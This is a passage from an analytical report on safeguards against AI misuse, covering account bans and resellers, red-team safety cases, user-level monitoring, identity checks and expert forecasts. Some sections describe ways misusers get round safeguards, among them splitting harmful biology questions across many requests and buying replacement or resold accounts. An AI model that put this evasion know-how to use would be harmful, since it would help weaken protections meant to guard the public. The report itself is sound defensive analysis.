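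Resale weakens that advantage, because the company sees the reseller's account and not the customer behind it. Qian fears that a terrorist who wanted help with a biological weapon could hide in the same way as a programmer who wants cheap access. She gives no example of this, but the services she describes would make it possible. The police might still recover the customer's prompts if the reseller kept them and the police could get access to a server in another country.

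Demand for verified accounts can also hurt people who have nothing to do with AI. It creates a market for stolen and purchased identities, which criminals can reuse to open fraudulent bank accounts. Qian points out that the victims are often people in poorer countries, who may then face the legal consequences.

### Honest users who lose access

Many of the blocked Russian accounts belonged to people in Russia, where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Closing them enforced a published rule, but doesn't show that their owners were doing anything harmful. One user said they had paid $200 a month for more than a year.

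The complaints from Russian passport holders elsewhere are more troubling. Besides the subscriber in New Zealand, people in Georgia and Armenia said they had lost their accounts after identity checks, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026). A user in Georgia published a letter in which Anthropic's security team cited "a large number of signals" of policy violations but did not name any. Another user appealed without success. Anthropic had charged the New Zealand subscriber for another period two days before suspending the account.

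Nationality may not be the cause of the bans. Anthropic's rules on supported countries concern where people and companies are based, not their citizenship, and Tech Times UK found no independently verified evidence that a Russian passport alone leads to a ban. Anthropic lists several grounds for banning an account after verification, including that the user created it in an unsupported location. Someone who opened an account in Moscow and later moved to Tbilisi might therefore lose it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that some Chinese passport holders have lost their accounts and others have kept them.

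The only estimate of the scale is weak. Life.ru, which receives state funding, quotes a technical lead at the Russian company MWS AI, who estimated that about nine in ten active Claude accounts in Russia had faced some restriction, from a request for identification to a complete block. Fewer than 5 percent of the users asked for documents passed the check. The estimate is based on industry contacts, social media posts and a survey of paying subscribers, and it excludes Russians living abroad.

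Life.ru also describes Anthropic's ban on employees of Russian companies as part of new rules from 12 November, but Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) corrects similar reports and dates the rule to the previous year.

Blocking a whole country is a poorly targeted way to reduce misuse. Suppose a country has 10,000 accounts, 100 of them held by misusers. If the company blocks 90 percent of all accounts regardless of what people do with them, 90 misusers and 8,910 honest users lose access, or 99 honest users for every misuser. The misusers can also switch to an open-weight model as easily as anyone else.

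## Red-team tests and expert judgement of AI safeguards

Before a company releases a new model, nobody outside has misused it, so there are no banned accounts or resale prices to study. The company can pay people to attack its safeguards (red-teaming) or ask experts how well the safeguards would work. Both methods can produce an estimate of how much misuse the safeguards will prevent, but the estimate depends heavily on guesses about how long a misuser would keep trying.

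### From testers' hours to an estimate of risk

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) sets one out for an imaginary developer whose model could help an amateur cause large-scale harm without safeguards. The developer wants to show that the safeguards keep the expected harm below a set threshold.

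The imaginary developer combines refusals and filters with friction. Users who keep making suspicious requests lose their accounts, and an identity check makes it hard for them to open new ones.

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what a misuser would need. Testers then try to get useful answers from the protected model, and the developer records how many requests each tester has gotten the model to fulfill after a given time. Testers earn more if they succeed, so they have a reason to try hard.

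The main test leaves out real bans because they would interrupt the testers and make the results erratic. Instead, the developer tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds time to their score. The added time is the number of hours it takes to replace a banned account, which a separate group estimates by trying to get past the identity check. Experts then adjust the result for illegal methods, which testers can't use.

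The last step turns hours into risk:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × average chance of success × harm per success

Experts estimate how an amateur's chance of success would grow with time spent, both without the model and with an unprotected version of it. The safeguards slow that progress. In a hypothetical example, an amateur needs answers to 200 requests, which would take 40 days with an unprotected model. If getting past the safeguards adds 60 days, the same progress takes 100 days.

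Suppose also that ten amateurs a year try, and that each has a 10 percent chance of success after getting all 200 answers and no chance before that. If all ten would persist for 40 days, the unprotected model leads to an average of one success a year. If five of them would give up before day 100, the safeguards cut that average to 0.5. If amateurs would average 0.2 successes a year without the model, the protected model adds 0.3 a year.

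Now suppose nine of the ten would keep going for 100 days. The testers' result is still 60 days, but the protected model leads to 0.9 successes a year and adds 0.7. The same safeguards look much worse because the misusers are more determined, and paid testers can't show how determined real misusers are.

| Quantity | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Time needed to get past the content safeguards | Measured with testers, then extrapolated |
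| Time needed to replace a banned account | Measured with testers, adjusted by experts |
| Help that an unprotected model would give | Estimated by experts from tests of the model |
| Chance of success without the model | Estimated by experts |
| Time that misusers would spend before giving up | Estimated by experts |
| Number of attempts per year | Estimated by experts and held fixed |
| Harm per success | Estimated by experts |

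The calculation assumes a fixed number of attempts, so safeguards can reduce risk only by making attempts fail. It leaves out people who see an identity check and never begin. It also leaves out the fear of exposure, because the only burden it includes is time. Both omissions could make an identity check look less useful than it is.

A capable model may encourage more people to attempt misuse. To estimate how AI changes the number of attempted cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) multiplies the number of attackers by the attempts each one makes, then divides the result with AI by the result without it. If AI raised the number of attackers from 10 to 15 and the attempts per attacker from two to three, there would be 45 attempts instead of 20, or 2.25 times as many. The study's models generally show an increase in attacks, but they estimate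 the effect of AI, not of friction.

Clymer and colleagues call their calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They argue that an uncertain model is usually better than none, and that a developer can choose cautious parameter values. They also warn that too much caution would raise false alarms and burden companies needlessly.

### Why the safety case is about novices

The safety case covers only novices, meaning people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. It counts only attempts that take more than two weeks. Someone who spends that long trying to cause large-scale harm is clearly determined, despite having little skill or money. A safety case of this kind therefore tests whether safeguards can stop determined amateurs, and barely addresses casual misuse.

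Red-team tests should give a cautious estimate of how long a novice would need to get past safeguards, because a company can hire testers who are more skilled than a lone amateur. The tests are a less reliable guide to a hostile intelligence service, which might need much less time than the testers did. A company would struggle to hire a team with as much staff, money and freedom to break the law as such a service has.

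The developer must therefore argue separately that the model doesn't add much risk by helping skilled groups. The safety case bases this claim on experts' reading of tests of the model's abilities. The claim might be hard to defend for hacking, since Anthropic has already caught suspected state-sponsored hackers using Claude.

The argument is also weak when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm. The imaginary developer promises to correct any dangerous weakness within a month. In one simulation, the safeguards fail completely, but the risk takes three months to pass the threshold because attempts are slow. If an attempt took only a few days, a correction after a month would come too late.

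A test of one company's model also provides little evidence about where blocked misusers go. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety research group FAR.AI, found that safeguards vary greatly between companies and between kinds of harm, and that testers could beat some of them quickly and cheaply.

Poorly protected rival models can even make a developer's safety case look stronger. The developer estimates the risk its model adds by subtracting the risk that would exist without it, which should include what people could do with other companies' models. If a poorly protected rival raised that existing risk from 0.2 to 0.5 successes a year, the protected model in the first example would appear to add no risk, even though the public would be no safer.

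### Monitoring and the price of a new account

Filters that judge one request at a time can fail to catch misuse spread over many harmless-looking requests. A man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT, among other things, whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, a question thousands of people might ask for innocent reasons.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested how much a model helps when misuse is spread out in this way. They used 50 multiple-choice biology questions that were too hard for weak models and usually refused by well-protected ones. When they asked GPT-5 the questions directly, it answered 1 percent correctly, mainly because it refused. When they spread the task over several requests, it answered 51 percent correctly, although guessing would have produced some of those correct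 answers.

They then compared detectors that judged single requests with detectors that judged a user's most suspicious requests together. A detector's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen harmful case as more suspicious than a harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Judging requests together raised one detector's score from 0.76 to 0.79 and a larger model's from 0.71 to 0.86. The users were simulated, and false alarms increased when harmful requests made up only a small share of a user's requests.

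A detector with a score of 0.86 still makes many mistakes. Suppose 100 of a company's 100,000 users are misusers, and its detector flags 75 of them along with a fifth of the honest users. The company would flag 19,980 honest people, far too many to ban. It could instead ask only the flagged users for identification, much as Anthropic has done with some flagged accounts. In Anderljung and Hazell's terms, a misuser would be 3.75 times as likely as an honest user to face the check, whereas a check on everyone reaches both equally.

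User-level monitoring works only if the company can tell which requests come from the same person. Brown and colleagues assume that it can, but acknowledge that a determined misuser could switch between accounts. They suggest that companies use stronger identity or payment checks to make disposable identities harder to get, but they did not test any such check. Resellers also make users harder to tell apart, because one account may carry the requests of many customers.

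A ban also means little if a new account is cheap. Suppose that each harmful request carries a 5 percent chance of a ban. An account then lasts for 20 requests on average, and a person who needs 1,000 requests needs about 50 accounts. These cost $250 if an account costs $5, but $10,000 if it costs $200. For large numbers of requests,

cost of accounts ≈ requests needed × chance of a ban per request × price of an account

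Monitoring determines the chance that an account is banned, and friction determines much of the account's price. Doubling either the chance or the price doubles the misuser's cost, so monitoring and friction each make the other more valuable. An expensive account is little obstacle if the company never closes it. Resold accounts have cost much closer to $5 than to $200.

At $200 an account, the 1,000 requests would use up a third of the $30,000 that a novice might have, but the expense would be negligible for a government. A higher price can therefore hinder determined people with little money more than those with a lot.

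The price of replacement accounts matters much less to someone who needs only a few answers. With the same 5 percent chance of a ban on each request, a person who makes five requests has a 77 percent chance of finishing without losing an account. They would usually need only one account, so an identity check could deter them by revealing their name, but not by making replacements more expensive.

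*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that when institutions such as courts and patent offices limit AI-assisted submissions, people can evade the limit by opening more accounts if nobody verifies their identity. It also argues that identity checks without a limit do not reduce the volume. Rate limits and identity checks on an AI system depend on each other in the same way.

When banned accounts are expensive to replace, wrongful bans are also worse for honest users. If each harmless request carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a wrongful ban, a person who made 1,000 requests in a year would have about a 10 percent chance of losing their account. A misuser might buy another verified account the same day, but an honest user would have to appeal or go without if the company allows only one verified account per person.

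### What experts expected

Experts had doubts about identity checks in 2024, before OpenAI began to require ID from organisations that wanted its advanced models. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts to judge 27 safety measures. One was to check customers' identities before letting them use models with very high misuse potential or produce large amounts of output.

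Several experts thought that such checks could reduce deliberate misuse, particularly by less sophisticated people. They expected more benefit against weapons and attacks on infrastructure than against bias or harm to democracy. But many doubted that the checks would stop governments or other advanced attackers, and some pointed out that people could run models on their own computers. Others worried about privacy and about excluding legitimate users.

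The survey asked the experts to assume that every measure was legally required, well run and overseen by a competent regulator. Even under these favourable assumptions, they had doubts about identity checks, which did not make the study's list of eight priority measures, although input and output filtering did. The sample was not representative, since only a quarter of the 303 people invited took part and 8 percent of those worked in industry.

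In a preliminary survey, 15 people rated 37 measures. Restrictions on users with a history of misuse, including bans and limits on how often they could use a model, were among the five lowest rated. One person explained, "Too easy to open new accounts". That objection applies more to the $5 account in the example above than to the $200 one.

The experts mostly distinguished misusers by skill and resources rather than determination. They thought identity checks might stop the group that includes the safety case's determined amateur, so their answers don't support the idea that friction stops only casual misuse.

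The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a later survey in which the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent. The estimate rose to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4 percent if AI companies also protected their models against evasion and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

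The experts thus expected the measures to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. They judged the measures as a package, so their forecasts don't show how much of the reduction would come from the AI safeguards. Screening by DNA suppliers is also a form of friction, and people could not avoid it by switching to another chatbot.

Forecasts like these can be badly wrong. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the results of a randomised trial of 153 novices in a biology laboratory. The median forecast was that 27 percent of novices with access to AI would complete three core tasks, but only 5.2 percent did. The rate was 6.6 percent among novices who had only the internet, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Virologists overestimated the success rate more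 than people with strong forecasting records did.

The trial used models from mid-2025 and can't show how much the far more capable models of late 2026 would help. Experts have also made the opposite mistake and underestimated AI. Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

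Safety cases need similar judgements. Parry and colleagues' participants also estimated the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 before they knew the trial's results. A quarter of them put it at 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 percent or more, at least 200 times as high. If experts disagreed that much about the number of attempts or their chance of success, measuring testers' hours precisely would do little to reduce uncertainty about the risk.

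### No direct test

There is little evidence on how well safeguards work once a model is in public use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, call this a key challenge for policymakers and note that developers vary widely in how much they disclose. The report, which covers evidence published before December 2025, says that attacks on safeguards had become less successful but still succeeded at a relatively high rate. Its summary of technical safeguards includes user monitoring but not identity checks or rate limits.

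Bengio and colleagues come close to saying that friction stops only casual misusers. They write that removing an open-weight model from hosting sites creates a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, while motivated people can still find copies elsewhere. That is plausible, but their report gives no figures for how many people in either group give up.

Red-team reports rarely show whether friction deters opportunistic misuse more than determined misuse. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that most red-team exercises end once the model produces harmful content, and that they seldom measure what motivated people could have done with ordinary tools such as a search engine. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) adds that researchers have done little to systematically describe the different kinds of people who might misuse a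 model. Estimates of how long these people would persist therefore have little evidence behind them.

No published study appears to have varied the friction on an AI system and measured the effect on both minor and serious misuse. The Grok paywall came closest to such a test, but X changed its filters within days and nobody compared minor with serious abuse. Google's study of login checks compared attackers who put in different amounts of effort, but it covered break-ins to other people's accounts rather than AI misuse.

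An AI company could test this directly by requiring an identity check from a randomly chosen group of new users. The effect on serious misuse would be hard to measure because such misuse is rare. Suppose each group has a million users, and without the check 10,000 of them would commit minor abuse and ten would commit serious abuse. If the check halved both, the fall from 10,000 to 5,000 would be unmistakable, but the fall from ten to five could easily be chance. The company might wrongly conclude that the check had reduced only minor abuse. The Los Angeles study similarly had too few homicides to show whether lockdown affected them.

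The check could also change how much misuse the company detects. If it made people keep to one account, the company could link more of their requests and might record more misuse even if misuse fell. Independent reviewers could reduce this problem by judging a random sample of conversations from both groups without knowing who had passed the check, although the sample would contain very few serious cases.
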